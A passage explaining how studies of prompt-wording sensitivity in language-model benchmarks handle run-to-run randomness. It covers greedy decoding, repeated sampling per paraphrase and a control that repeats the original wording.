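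Faghih et al. and Hua et al. avoid random variation between runs by making the model always choose the most probable next word, so repeating a prompt should give the same answer. This isolates the effect of wording, but many users don't have this setting. A model that is almost undecided between two answers may switch with any small change to the prompt, whereas with random sampling it would give both answers over repeated runs of every wording.

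Romanou and colleagues used this setting for Claude Opus 4.5 but ran each test only once, so they acknowledge that they can't separate randomness from the effect of the prompt and treat the prompt's share of the variance as an upper limit. Randomness affects the accuracy losses less because they are measured over whole benchmarks.

When a task involves random choice, as creative writing does, the evaluator needs several answers per wording. *AlienBench* (2026), which measures how novel a model's descriptions of alien life are, collected ten answers from each model for each paraphrase of its prompt. One model's mean score was 5.16 with the original wording and between 5.27 and 7.97 with the five paraphrases. According to the paper, ten answers may be too few, and noise may explain part of the disagreement between the rankings.

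A direct control is to repeat the original wording as many times as there are variants and compute the same worst-case score from the repeats. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly in all 11 repeats and 45% under all 11 wordings (invented figures), the 15-point difference is an estimate of how much rewording lowered the worst-case score. The rest of the gap between the average score and the 45% worst-case score would have appeared without rewording.
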